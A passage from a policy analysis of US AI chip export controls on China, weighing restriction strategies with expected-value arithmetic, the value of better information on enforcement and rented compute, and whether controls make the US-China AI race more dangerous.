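| Restrict permanently | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 |
| Restrict for a year, then lift the controls if the lead is not decisive | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 |
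| Allow sales for a year, then restrict if the lead is decisive | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

In the third plan, a year of unnecessary controls is assumed to do 1 unit of harm. In the fourth, late controls are assumed to bring a benefit of only 4 units, because China keeps the chips it bought in the meantime. Restricting first is better under these assumptions, but if a single year of controls made Chinese companies switch to Huawei for good, it would do the full 3 units of harm and allowing sales first would be better. The 2022 controls have already been in force for four years, so much of this harm may be done, and lifting the controls now would not reverse it.

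The International Center for Law & Economics recommends flexible rules for this reason. But flexibility can also do harm, as Washington's reversals over the H20 chip did. Chatham House notes that such changes make it hard for allies in the chip supply chain to plan. Governments can avoid some of this harm by announcing in advance what would make them change the rules, such as a working Chinese EUV machine or a sudden acceleration in AI research.

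Another approach is to rule out options that risk the worst outcomes before weighing anything else. Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which AI strategies are permissible. But such a risk may exist with or without chip controls. Amodei fears that developers could lose control of AI if they have no time to make it safe. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that if China no longer needs Taiwan's chips, a war over Taiwan could hurt the United States more than China, which might make Beijing more willing to start one. If every option carries some risk of catastrophe, officials still have to judge which risk is larger.

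*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends putting less weight on the race itself and adopting measures that help the United States avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its later options open. This approach makes the decision about whether to sell chips less consequential, though it does not settle it.

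### The value of better information

Information is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose that p is 40 percent and C is 3, and officials think it equally likely that enforcement is tight (B = 10) or leaky (B = 2). The expected values of restricting sales are:

- tight enforcement: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2
- leaky enforcement: 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0

Without knowing which is true, officials should restrict sales, which gives an average of 0.6. If they knew, they would restrict sales only under tight enforcement, which gives an average of 1.1. The information is therefore worth 0.5. If p were 10 percent, they should allow sales in either case, and if it were 80 percent, they should restrict them in either case. At either value of p, the information would be worth nothing for this decision.

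Rented compute is a good place to look for such information. Estimates of how much compute Chinese firms rent are far too imprecise to show how much the controls let through. Cloud companies could improve them by reporting to BIS how much compute they provide to customers with a Chinese parent. The November 2026 rule makes such reports more urgent, because without them officials won't know whether Chinese firms have stopped renting or started renting through intermediaries. But customers may object to the loss of privacy, and some may move to providers outside the reach of American law.

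*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the controls: that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through another country, and prevent access to equivalent compute through the cloud. The controls provide none of these abilities. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address part of the problem by requiring companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

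To judge the argument about dependence, officials also need to know how fast Chinese chipmakers are improving. The controls make this harder to find out. CSIS reports that American and allied chip companies have been less able to follow China's industry since they reduced their business there. Counting working Chinese chips and measuring their real speed would help show whether protection has strengthened Huawei or only raised its market share.

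Officials have to watch AI research itself to judge whether a lead in compute will be decisive, because reports from cloud companies can't show that. In particular, they need to watch how much faster the research goes when AI does more of the work.

### Do controls make the race more dangerous?

Some critics argue that the controls increase the danger they are supposed to reduce. If Beijing believes that Washington wants to hold China back permanently, it may speed up its own AI projects, take less care over safety and refuse to negotiate. Liu and Lee report that China has already responded to the chip controls with export curbs on critical minerals and a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Amodei proposed slowing AI development and tightening the controls in the same essay, which Beijing dismissed as Cold War thinking. Beijing might have been more receptive to the proposal to slow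 down if he had not also called for tighter controls.

Amodei answered the objection in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, saying that he was still concerned about a race but did not think this conflicted with supporting export controls. He worried about what would happen if the United States and China were evenly matched. A long lead lets a developer pause for safety tests that it would have little time to run with a rival close behind.

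This reply holds only if the leader actually uses its lead to slow down. American companies also race against one another, which controls on China do not prevent. A long American lead could make the follower more reckless, since a government that expects to lose may steal models or skip tests to catch up, or it could convince that government that catching up is hopeless and lead it to invest elsewhere. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that China's decision whether to race depends partly on how hard Beijing thinks catching up would be, which American controls can change. Nobody has good evidence about which reaction is more likely.

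The break-even formula can include the harm from a more dangerous race. If that harm is 4 in the world where AI proves decisive, the benefit of restricting sales falls from 10 to 6, and p must exceed 3 ÷ 9, or 33 percent, instead of 23 percent. The objection therefore weakens the case for controls without defeating it. If the race did more harm than the lead was worth, the case would fail at any value of p.

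How Washington uses the controls may affect mistrust as much as how strict they are. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that governments once adjusted export controls only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and never as leverage in negotiations. If Washington trades chip licences for rare earth minerals, Beijing learns that retaliation works and has reason to doubt that the controls were ever about safety. Controls tied to a stated risk, with published conditions for lifting them, would give Beijing something to negotiate about. The clearest such condition would be an agreement by both countries to slow down, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.
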